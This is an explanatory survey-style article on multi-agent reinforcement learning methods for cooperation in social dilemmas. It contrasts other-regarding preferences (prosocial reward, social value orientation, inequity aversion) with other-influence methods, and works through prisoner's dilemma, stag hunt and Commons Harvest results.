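# Other-regarding preferences and other-influence: two groups of cooperation algorithms in multi-agent reinforcement learning

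## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the two groups of methods

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. When all the agents receive the same reward, they share a goal and the difficulty is coordination. When each agent has its own reward, their interests may conflict, and agents that learn only from their own rewards often settle into behaviour that leaves them all worse off than they could have been.

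*Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) describes social dilemmas as situations in which choices are interdependent and individually rational choices can lead to poor results for society. More exactly, each player gains by defecting, or fears exploitation if it cooperates, though all do better if all cooperate. A fishery that every boat overfishes is an example.

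Researchers have proposed many algorithms to get learning agents to cooperate in such dilemmas. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts 28 of them into four types, and twenty fall under either "other-regarding preferences" or "other-influence". With other-regarding preferences, an agent's objective includes how the other agents fare. With other-influence, an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the others will do later. Other-regarding preferences therefore seem to change an agent's goals, while other-influence seems to change how it pursues them. It is harder to tell whether the twenty algorithms actually divide this way, because that depends on how each one works.

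### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have two players and two moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects without knowing its co-player's choice. "Co-player" is the usual term for any other agent in the game, whether or not the agents' interests agree. In each cell below, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is its co-player's.

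| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent can receive one of four payoffs: R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; T = 5, the temptation payoff for a lone defector; and S = 0, the sucker's payoff for a lone cooperator.

Du and colleagues give the conditions under which a game of this form is a social dilemma. Players must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (R > P) and to cooperating alone (R > S). Mutual cooperation must also give a higher total payoff than taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 6 against 5). Finally, players must have a motive to defect, which can be greed, fear or both. Greed is present when defecting is the better response to a cooperator (T > R), and fear when it is the better response to a defector (P >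 S).

The prisoner's dilemma gives players two motives to defect, greed and fear. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, a survey by Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024), explains that other games contain only one. In the stag hunt, a player defects only for fear that its co-player will, and in hawk-dove, also known as chicken, only out of greed. A method that addresses greed may therefore not address fear.

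With the payoffs above, defecting is better whatever the co-player does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Yet both players would do better under mutual cooperation, which earns them 3 each instead of 1.

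### How a learning agent works

A reward is the number that an agent receives after a single step. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. At this γ, each agent's return in the prisoner's dilemma is 30 if both always cooperate and 10 if both always defect.

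A policy is the rule an agent uses to act, and it assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. In the larger environments, a neural network computes these probabilities from what the agent observes, and the agent learns by changing the network's parameters, written as θ.

Many of the algorithms change θ by policy gradient. The agent plays for a while and records what it did and what return followed, and the training procedure then shifts the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return, J(θ). Du and colleagues write this direction as

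$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right].$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking that action there. The gradient of the logarithm gives the change in θ that makes the action more likely, and Q scales that change. In practice, programmers usually subtract V(s), the agent's average return from that situation, from Q(s, a). The difference, Q − V, is called the advantage of the action. Learning makes actions with a positive advantage more frequent and those with a negative advantage rarer.

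A Markov game extends this to several agents. In each state, every agent picks an action, and the combined actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Usually an agent observes only part of the state. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game with the incentives of a social dilemma, in which cooperation and defection are whole policies instead of single moves. To check for these incentives, researchers fix one policy that cooperates and one that defects, run the game many times with each pairing, and average the returns. If the resulting R, P, T and S satisfy the inequalities above, the game is a sequential social dilemma. With more than two players, fear means that defectors earn more than cooperators when few agents cooperate, and greed means that they earn more when many do.

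Sequential dilemmas are more realistic than matrix games, but they make cooperation harder to learn. In a matrix game an agent only has to choose to cooperate, while in a sequential dilemma it must also learn how to do so, and it can cooperate to different degrees. An agent that fails to cooperate may have found that defection earns more reward, or it may never have discovered how to cooperate.

The definitions below distinguish extrinsic reward, which the environment gives an agent, from intrinsic reward, which is any term the designer adds to the extrinsic reward during training. Intrinsic reward may or may not concern the welfare of others.

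### Why naive learners drift towards defection

A naive learner improves its own return while treating its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough that we can work out what happens when two naive learners play it.

Suppose that the agent cooperates with probability p and its co-player with probability q. The agent's expected payoff in one round is

$$V_1 = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 4q - pq.$$

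A naive learner follows the derivative of its expected payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating, p, with q held fixed. This derivative is −(1 + q), which is negative for every value of q, so each learning step lowers p. By symmetry, each of the co-player's steps lowers q. The pull towards defection is strongest when the co-player always cooperates. If both agents begin by cooperating half the time, each earns 2.25 on average, but as both follow their own gradients, each ends up earning 1.

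The agent's gradient leaves out the agent's effect on its co-player. The co-player's payoff rises with p at the rate 4 − q, which is at least 3. When the agent cooperates one percentage point less often, it gains between 0.01 and 0.02, and its co-player loses between 0.03 and 0.04. The gradient also leaves out any response by the co-player, because it treats q as fixed, although q affects the agent's own payoff much more than p does. The two groups of methods correspond roughly to these two omissions. A designer can include the co-player's loss in the agent's objective, or make the agent account for how q may depend on what it does.

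Repeating the game makes such a dependence possible. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier moves. The strategy tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates at first and then copies the co-player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, at γ = 0.9, an agent that always cooperates gets a return of 30, one that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets about 26, and one that always defects gets 14. A selfish agent therefore does best by cooperating, provided that the co-player reciprocates.

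Naive learners rarely learn to reciprocate. At the start of training their policies are close to random, and a co-player that acts at random does not punish defection or reward cooperation. Defecting raises an agent's reward in the current round without lowering it later, so both agents learn to defect first. According to the LessWrong post *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, two standard independent learners in the iterated game almost always end in mutual defection. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) makes the more general and more careful claim that naive algorithms typically converge to Pareto-dominated outcomes, even in the simplest dilemmas. An outcome is Pareto-dominated if some other outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none.

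### Four test games

Studies in this literature reuse the same few environments, and the simplest is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. If the state is only the pair of moves from the previous round, a policy needs just five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible pairs. Researchers can therefore see exactly which strategy an algorithm has learned.

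The Coin Game presents a similar conflict on a small grid. Two agents, one red and one blue, pick up coins that are randomly coloured red or blue. An agent gains 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents take every coin they can reach, half of the coins they take will be the wrong colour on average. Each coin then gives 1 to the agent that takes it and an average loss of 1 to the other, so the expected total is zero. If each agent collects only its own colour, neither loses anything. Cooperating therefore means leaving coins of the other agent's colour, forgoing 1 each time to spare that agent a loss of 2.

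Clean Up is a public goods problem, in which each agent has an incentive to let others do the work. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. A river feeds the orchard and steadily fills with pollution, which slows the growth of apples, and beyond a threshold no apples grow. Agents can clean the river, but they collect no apples while doing so, and any agent can collect the apples that grow as a result.

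Clean Up is difficult for a second reason that has little to do with selfishness. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, note that pollution in the default setting builds up faster than a single agent can remove it. If the game starts heavily polluted, an agent may have to clean for many steps in a row before any apple appears. When they tuned their learning algorithm on a one-player version, they capped the pollution so that any cleaning would make some apples grow. A poor score in Clean Up can therefore mean either that the agents free-ride or that they never discovered the benefits of cleaning.

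In Commons Harvest, which older papers call Commons or Harvest, agents are tempted to take too many apples. Each apple is again worth 1, and an apple is more likely to regrow when more apples remain near it. If the agents strip a patch bare, it never recovers. Mu and colleagues describe versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest in which agents can also punish one another with a penalty beam, which takes 50 from the agent it hits and 1 from the agent that fires it.

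Commons Harvest also shows that naive learners do not always defect. Willis and colleagues trained agents on their own rewards alone, starting with a single agent and adding others until there were seven. They used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and repeated the training with five random seeds. With two to four agents, the apples kept growing in all five runs. With five to seven, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate all the apples and none grew back. They argue that an agent gets the whole benefit of an apple it picks but shares the loss from slower regrowth with everyone else, and that its share of the loss shrinks as the group grows. A method that appears to produce cooperation in a small group may therefore owe some of its success to the size of the group, so such a claim needs at least a comparison with naive learners in the same environment.

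### The classification

Du and colleagues classify algorithms for sequential social dilemmas by mechanism into two types, other-regarding preferences and other-influence, with ten entries each. They define the first type to include both agents that "intrinsically care about the welfare of others" and agents that "modify the extrinsic game rewards of other agents". In the second type, an agent considers how its actions will affect "the future behaviour of their fixed co-players". The word "fixed" is odd, since several of the listed algorithms assume a co-player that is still learning.

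| Type | Algorithm | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Other-regarding preferences | Prosocial | Adds a reward proportional to the group's average |
| | Inequity aversion | Penalises differences between agents' rewards |
| | Evolving motivations | Lets an evolutionary process tune the social part of the reward |
| | PED-DQN | Counts the rewards only of agents within view |
| | SVO (social value orientation) | Sets a target ratio between others' reward and one's own |
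| | Gifting | Adds an action that hands reward to another agent |
| | Gifting for prosociality | Applies gifts to coordination games |
| | Relational networks | Fixes a graph of social ties in advance |
| | D3C | Searches for a mixture of rewards that reduces the cost of selfishness |
| | Auto-aligning incentives | Makes further use of D3C |
| Other-influence | Hierarchical social agency | Judges whether a co-player is cooperating and responds in kind |
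| | CCC (consequentialist conditional cooperation) | Makes that judgement from the agent's own rewards |
| | LOLA | Anticipates the co-player's next learning step |
| | Imitation | Rewards an agent for matching its co-player's niceness |
| | Cooperation degree | Matches how far the co-player cooperates |
| | SOS | Makes LOLA more robust |
| | Social influence | Rewards an agent for changing what others do |
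| | LIO (Learning to Incentivise Others) | Learns which payments to make to co-players |
| | Cooperative learning | Lets a group retaliate against selfish behaviour |
| | M-FOS | Shapes co-players without a differentiable model of them |

The two remaining types are smaller. In the three entries under reputation and norms, agents assess whether their co-players follow social rules and adjust their own behaviour accordingly. In the five entries under contracts, agents can commit to joint actions or to promises of future reward.

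In their commentary, Du and colleagues go beyond the short definitions. They write that altruism gives an agent reason to act for the good of the group whatever the others do, while under other-influence its prosocial behaviour depends on what the others do. This dependence protects the agent from exploitation and leaves it open to reciprocal cooperation. Their model is tit-for-tat. The contrast fits the conditional strategies near the top of the second list well, but it fits less well for an agent that receives a bonus for any kind of influence.

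The second half of the definition of other-regarding preferences can include agents with purely selfish aims. Someone who pays a neighbour to keep the street clean fits it whether they care about the neighbour or simply want a clean street. Du and colleagues acknowledge as much when they explain that gifting can benefit the giver if it makes the recipient more cooperative. Reward transfer also appears in three of their four types. They class gifting under other-regarding preferences, LIO under other-influence, and the exchange of fixed portions of reward between agents under contracts. Some of these placements, and that of social influence, will prove doubtful once the algorithms have been described.

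### Later use of the two labels

The two labels have very different histories. "Other-regarding preferences" is an established term in economics, and researchers in this field used it before the review, for instance in the title of *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021). *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still uses the term, applying it to altruism and fairness together. Some researchers prefer "social preferences", as in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026).

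The term "other-influence" does not seem to have caught on. There may be an isolated use, but work on the same algorithms generally uses other names. The most common is "opponent shaping", which covers only part of the group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* uses it for techniques by which an agent nudges its co-players' learning towards equilibria that it prefers. Zhou and colleagues use the same term, as does *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies the idea to language models. The term does not extend naturally to tit-for-tat-like strategies, which respond to what a co-player does and need no theory of how it learns. Willis, Du and Leibo, who co-wrote the review, have themselves since grouped the methods differently. Their 2025 study of Commons Harvest, written with a fourth author, discusses gifting, LIO and contracts together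 as ways of transferring reward.

This division is one of several possible ones. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, groups methods by the institution that sustains cooperation: repetition, reputation, mediation by a third party, or contract. The same agents can be used with different institutions.

Mu and colleagues group methods by whether the designer is a planner or a participant. A planner wants a group of agents to do well together and can shape the motives of all of them. A participant controls one agent and has to deal with co-players of unknown character. The planner's methods use intrinsic motivation, which includes inequity aversion, social value orientation and social influence, or external motivation, which includes gifting and LIO. The participant's methods include strategies that adapt to the co-player's behaviour, along with LOLA, SOS and M-FOS. This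 grouping agrees with that of Du and colleagues on the most typical members of each group, such as inequity aversion and LOLA. The two differ on social influence, LIO and imitation, which Du and colleagues count as other-influence and Mu and colleagues place on the planner's side.

Mu and colleagues also point out that few studies compare planner mechanisms with one another. Most compare a game with a mechanism to the same game without it, because the mechanisms make different assumptions about what agents can observe and are therefore hard to compare fairly.

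## Adding others' rewards to one's own: prosocial reward and social value orientation

The most direct way to give an agent an other-regarding preference is to add its co-player's reward to its own. Researchers call the result a prosocial reward:

$$r_{\text{own}} + w\, r_{\text{co-player}}$$

The designer chooses the weight w. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at w = 1 it values its co-player's reward as much as its own, and a negative w makes it competitive. With several co-players, the designer can use either the average or the sum of their rewards, though in a large group the sum can outweigh the agent's own reward. The agent is still a naive learner, but it follows the gradient of the new total instead of its own reward alone.

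### How large the weight must be

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used above, the agent's objective becomes:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a defector, cooperating is better when 5w > 1 + w, or w > 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better only when 3 + 3w > 5, or w > 2/3. With these payoffs, increasing w therefore removes fear well before it removes greed. Each threshold is the agent's loss from cooperating divided by the co-player's gain. Cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 and gives the co-player 4, so the threshold is (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4. Cooperating with a cooperator loses the agent 2 and gives the co-player 3, so the threshold is (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

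When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, the agent's best response is the opposite of its co-player's action, and the game becomes hawk-dove. For example, at w = 1/2, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 and cooperating yields 4.5, while against a defector, cooperating yields 2.5 and defecting yields 1.5. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each, one player cooperates while the other defects.

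Two naive learners with such a weight will usually end up in one of these. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, the derivative of the agent's objective with respect to its own probability of cooperating is

$$4w - 1 - (1 + w)q.$$

At w = 1/2 this is positive when q is below 2/3 and negative when q is above it. Two learners that start out identical would both settle at 2/3. But if one cooperates slightly more than the other, it pushes the other towards defecting, which in turn pushes the first towards cooperating, until one earns 0 every round and the other earns 5. Their total of 5 is well above the 2 from mutual defection and not far below the 6 from mutual cooperation, but one player gets all of it. Moderate concern on both sides can therefore produce a very unequal result.

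### One prosocial agent in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, players may defect out of fear but not greed, so prosocial reward only has to overcome fear. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) examines what happens when a designer controls only one of the players.

In their game two players either hunt or forage. If both hunt, each gets h, and if both forage, each gets m. If only one hunts, the hunter gets g and the forager c. The game is a generalised stag hunt when h > c ≥ m > g. Mutual hunting and mutual foraging are both equilibria, and where the players start decides which of them they reach. A player hunts only if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability above some threshold p\*. If α is the share of the agent's concern that goes to its partner, so that α = w/(1 + w), the threshold is

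$$p^* = \frac{(m - g) - \alpha(c - g)}{h + m - g - c}.$$

Suppose that h = 2, m = c = 1 and g = −2. A selfish player hunts only if it thinks its partner will hunt with probability above 3/4, while a player with w = 1 (α = 1/2) hunts if that probability is above 3/8. Mutual hunting therefore has a larger basin of attraction, meaning that more starting points lead to it. Once α reaches (m − g)/(c − g), the player hunts whatever it expects its partner to do, and a partner that learns will come to hunt too. In this example, α would have to reach 1, so the player would have to ignore its own reward. Setting w = 1 therefore makes mutual hunting more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

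Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained pairs of policy-gradient agents with h = 2 and m = c = 1, and varied g. Selfish pairs did badly when hunting alone was costly. Setting w = 1 for one agent helped almost as much as setting it for both. Since the pairs ended up either both hunting or both foraging, the prosocial agent gained along with its partner. A designer who cares only about their own agent's payoff may therefore have good reason to make it prosocial. Such an agent fits awkwardly into Du and colleagues' classification, because its objective includes its partner's reward, but the designer includes that reward to influence what the partner learns.

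A single prosocial agent helps less reliably in larger groups. With five agents on a star network, where everyone plays only with the central agent, making that agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all five would hunt. On a fully connected network, one agent had little influence on the outcome. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort among five players determines how well a joint project does, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial and the project's reward was high.

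Peysakhovich and Lerer also built several games in which agents had to learn longer sequences of actions. In one, called Harvest (a different game from Commons Harvest), a young plant gives a reward of 1 to whoever picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 to both players. A single prosocial agent helped because agents that move at random often pick mature plants by accident and learn that waiting earns more reward. A single prosocial agent helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt. The stag follows the nearest agent and usually gores it before the other happens to arrive, so even a prosocial agent learns to stay away. Changing the reward function can make cooperation more attractive only if agents come across it during training.

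They mention other drawbacks too. Where an agent has little influence on its partner's reward, adding that reward to its own mostly adds noise and slows learning. If the partner does not adapt, the prosocial agent would do better to play selfishly, and in a true social dilemma its partner may exploit it. They also advise against weights above 1, because the agent may then make sacrifices that leave the pair worse off in total. Up to w = 1, it gives up reward only when its partner gains more than it loses.

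### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation, or SVO, for a person's preferred way of dividing resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward for learning agents. They express the current division as an angle,

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i},$$

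where r<sub>i</sub> is the agent's own reward and r̄<sub>−i</sub> is the mean reward of the others. If the agent gets 1 while the others average 3, the angle is about 72°. Each agent has a target angle θ<sup>SVO</sup>, and it maximises

$$r_i - k\,\bigl|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\bigr|,$$

where k sets the size of the penalty for missing the target. (McKee and colleagues write this weight as w.) An agent with a target of 0° is individualistic, one with 45° wants equal rewards, and one with 90° wants everything to go to the others. Even the last of these still counts its own extrinsic reward in full.

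A prosocial agent is better off whenever its co-players gain, but an agent with a target angle of 45° is penalized if they get ahead of it, much as an inequity-averse agent would be. The angle depends only on the ratio between rewards, so the penalty stays the same if everyone earns twice as much.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Clean Up and in HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. Five agents from a population played together in each 1,000-step episode. In uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same target angle. In mixed populations, the angles varied around a mean, with standard deviations between about 6° and 11°. The table gives the average collective return for each kind of population, with an equality score in brackets, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent gets everything.

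| Population | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 (0.90) | 0 (0.34) |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 (0.94) | 2 (0.40) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

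The uniform populations at 45° did little better than the selfish ones, perhaps because selfish agents in HarvestPatch already divide the apples fairly evenly. Under the formula, an agent that wants equal shares then has little reason to change its behaviour, even though everyone's share is small.

The uniform altruists earned much more reward in total, but a small number of agents received most of it. Although every agent wanted the others to have the apples, some agents still had to eat them. Most agents worked for the group, and a few specialised in collecting the apples that this work made available. As with the two learners at w = 1/2, agents with identical motives ended up in very different roles.

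McKee and colleagues therefore also compared median returns, which a few rich agents cannot raise. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones. In Clean Up, it was 14.4 and 4.2. They credit diversity for the difference, but the design makes it hard to be sure, because the best mixed populations had a mean orientation of 75° and there was no uniform population at 75°. The amount of variation within mixed populations also had only a small effect in HarvestPatch, mainly where the mean was high, and no significant effect of this kind in Clean Up. Much of the advantage may have come from strong but incomplete altruism. However, McKee and colleagues had chosen k to suit uniform populations of altruists, which if anything favoured uniform populations in the comparison.

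The target angles changed behaviour in the intended direction. In one successful mixed population for each game, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch alone, kept further away from other harvesters, and removed more pollution. They also tended to go and clean while there were still apples to pick.

### What selfish agents learn from prosocial ones

In a follow-up, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, replaced the penalty with a simpler formula:

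$$r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta$$

Dividing by cos θ turns this back into a prosocial reward with w = tan θ. The two thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma, 1/4 and 2/3, correspond to angles of about 14° and 34°.

Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in two-player games where the players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they interact. One of these games has exactly the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here. The first two angles lie below both thresholds and the last two above, so we should expect the first two agents to defect and the last two to cooperate, whatever their co-player does. The trained agents did learn only unconditional strategies. Four selfish agents trained for comparison all behaved much like one another.

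These agents were then frozen, and a new, selfish agent was trained against them. In the stag hunt it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In chicken it learned the reverse, which is the best reply in that game. In the prisoner's dilemma it learned to defect against everyone. None of its training partners had ever withheld cooperation in response to a defection, so the ones that cooperated out of concern for others gave it no reason to reciprocate.

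Madhushani and colleagues hoped that training with such varied partners would also prepare an agent for unfamiliar co-players, but the evidence for this is slight. In the stag hunt, agents trained against the SVO population scored 0.88 with unfamiliar co-players, on a scale from 0 to 1, and agents trained against selfish partners scored 0.86. The agents trained against selfish partners scored higher in chicken (0.75 versus 0.70) and in the prisoner's dilemma (0.78 versus 0.74). All scores are averages over three training runs.

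### Credit assignment when rewards are pooled

An agent that learns from other agents' rewards faces the credit assignment problem of working out which of those rewards its own actions affected. If a distant co-player finds a rich patch of apples just as the agent turns left, a pooled reward reinforces turning left. An agent that does nothing can also receive a steady reward from its co-players' work and never learn that it could help. Researchers call this the "lazy agent" problem, and McKee and colleagues describe the division of roles among their uniform altruists as a peculiar variant of it.

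One remedy is for agents to send each other evaluations, which are more informative than rewards. *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations* (Hostallero, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents PED-DQN, an algorithm for agents that have separate rewards but some willingness to cooperate. The conference abstract gives credit assignment as a reason for not training all the agents on a single global reward. Instead, each agent evaluates what has just happened and sends the result to the agents it can observe, which gradually adjust their own rewards in response. The actions that look best in the short term then tend to become more cooperative.

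The evaluation uses a temporal difference, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the agent had expected. This should help with credit assignment, because a co-player has something to report only when a step differs from its expectations, such as when it loses its apples to a neighbour. The agents exchange these evaluations, although Du and colleagues summarise the method as counting the rewards of agents within view.

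BAROCCO, the algorithm that Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman propose in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, keeps the pooled reward and changes how agents learn from it. An agent's combined reward is (1 − λ) times its own reward plus λ times the welfare of the group. If welfare means the sum of all rewards, this works out to its own reward plus λ times everyone else's, so λ is the weight w under another name. The expected return splits in the same way:

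$$V_{\text{combined}} = (1-\lambda)\,V_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,V_{\text{group}}$$

The two parts can therefore be learned separately and combined when the agent acts. For the group part, Ivanov and colleagues use methods designed for fully cooperative teams. One of these, COMA, estimates the agent's own contribution by comparing the expected group return after its action with the average over the other actions it could have taken, while holding everyone else's actions fixed.

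The results depend heavily on the environment. In Eldorado, a survival game for two agents, mixing the rewards worked worse than selfishness. Each agent lost a point when it died, but an agent that died first did not receive the penalty for its partner's later death, so each tried to die first. BAROCCO avoided this by adding up the agents' expected returns instead of the rewards each one observed. In Commons Harvest, selfish agents collected about 200 apples per episode and BAROCCO agents more than 800, but simple mixing did even better. Credit assignment was apparently not the main obstacle there, and the more complicated method had its own drawbacks.

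Solving credit assignment does not make the outcome fair either. One version of BAROCCO with λ = 1 kept the agents in Eldorado alive longer on average, but mostly by letting one of them take the resources. Lowering λ to 0.5 made their lifespans longer and more equal. Ivanov and colleagues compare a fully social agent to a car that would wait at a crossroads forever if this shortened the average journey. Some self-interest prevents this. Another solution is to define group welfare as the return of the worst-off agent. In Commons Harvest, agents trained this way collected slightly fewer apples but shared them much more evenly.

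### Whom to care about

The agents described so far care equally about all the others. A designer can instead define a network of social ties and give each agent a share of the rewards of only those agents it is tied to. Haeri's reward-sharing relational networks, which Du and colleagues list as "relational networks", do this for three agents. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) reports that different networks led to different behaviour, but only in cooperative tasks without a social dilemma.

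Gao and Ventresca extended the idea to Commons Harvest and Clean Up, mostly with five agents and in some cases with up to 20. They tried three rules for whom an agent cares about:

- its direct neighbours in the network;
- only those neighbours with whom it forms a closed triangle, in which all three are tied to one another;
- only those neighbours who lie on a shortest path to the most central agent, meaning the one that links the most others.

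In each case the agent adds the full rewards of these neighbours to its own.

When agents cared about all their neighbours, one of the best-connected agents usually did the work. In Clean Up on a star network, the central agent did nothing but clean in all five training runs, while the others ate apples. It counted the apples of all four co-players as its own, while each co-player counted only the central agent's apples besides its own. When agents instead cared about the neighbours on the path to the most central agent, the central agent harvested almost all the time while others cleaned.

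With the triangle rule, some members of a triangle cleaned and others harvested. Agents outside the triangle never cleaned and benefited from the members' work. Concern for a limited group thus solved the free-rider problem within the group but did not stop outsiders from free-riding.

In Commons Harvest, well-connected agents often used the penalty beam more than others while collecting fewer apples. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as the well-connected agents punishing over-harvesters to protect the agents they cared about. On the star network, the central agent learned to do this in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at one another for their own benefit, and the group's return was the lowest for any network. It is therefore hard to tell from aggression alone whether an agent is prosocial.

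Agents can also learn the weights, so the designer need not fix them in advance. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each agent learns how to divide its reward between itself and its neighbours, in shares that add up to 1. The algorithm restricts sharing to neighbours because only their actions directly affect an agent's reward. RESVO, the method in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023), treats the shares an agent receives from others as its social value orientation. An agent that keeps 0.6 of its own reward and receives 0.2 of the reward of each of two co-players will behave as if it cared about both of them. Its co-players therefore partly choose its preferences, which makes the method similar to reward transfer. RESVO also responds to a general practical difficulty with prosocial rewards, that designers may not want other people's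 agents to know what rewards their own agents receive.

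## Penalising unequal rewards: inequity aversion

Unlike a prosocial agent, an inequity-averse agent loses reward whenever it and a co-player earn different amounts. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed this preference in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games, where many subjects give away part of a sum that they could keep. They gave each of N players the utility

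$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0).$$

The first sum covers the co-players that earn more than the agent, and α sets the size of the penalty for being behind them. The second covers those that earn less, and β sets the size of the penalty for being ahead. The two terms are usually called envy and guilt, though in a learning agent they are only penalties in a formula. Fehr and Schmidt expected most people to mind being behind more than being ahead, which means α > β.

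### Envy and guilt in the prisoner's dilemma

With the standard payoffs, the agent's utility becomes:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | −5α |
| Agent defects | 5 − 5β | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 3 > 5 − 5β, which means β > 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating yields −5α and defecting yields 1. The guilt weight β doesn't affect either payoff, and the envy weight α only makes cooperating worse, so defection remains the best reply however large the weights are.

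A guilt weight above 0.4 therefore removes greed but leaves fear, which turns the game into a stag hunt, where the agent's best reply is to do whatever its co-player does. The agent can learn this conditional cooperation without a model of its co-player, because it only has to learn which action yields more utility against the co-player it has. A moderate prosocial weight instead removes fear but leaves greed, and so turns the game into hawk-dove.

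Two such agents may still end up defecting. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, the derivative of the agent's expected utility with respect to its own probability of cooperating is

$$(5\beta - 2)\,q - (1 + 5\alpha)(1 - q).$$

Two naive learners that start by cooperating half the time will move towards cooperation only if the guilt weight β exceeds the envy weight α by more than 0.6. A guilt weight of 0.7 is enough without envy, but not with an envy weight of 0.1. If α is larger than β, as Fehr and Schmidt expected of people, the condition never holds. Envy only hinders cooperation here, because an agent can avoid falling behind a defector only by defecting too.

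A selfish naive learner that defects often enough will also cause a guilty agent to start defecting. Guilt thus limits the agent's losses but does not teach a selfish co-player to cooperate.

### Comparing rewards over time

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted this utility to games with many steps. The difficulty is that agents seldom earn rewards at the same moment. If one agent eats an apple now and another ate one three steps ago, the rewards for the current step look unequal although the agents are doing equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

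$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t.$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ is a second constant that makes old rewards fade faster. At each step the agent receives its extrinsic reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, which use these smoothed rewards in place of r. Each agent can see every other agent's smoothed rewards.

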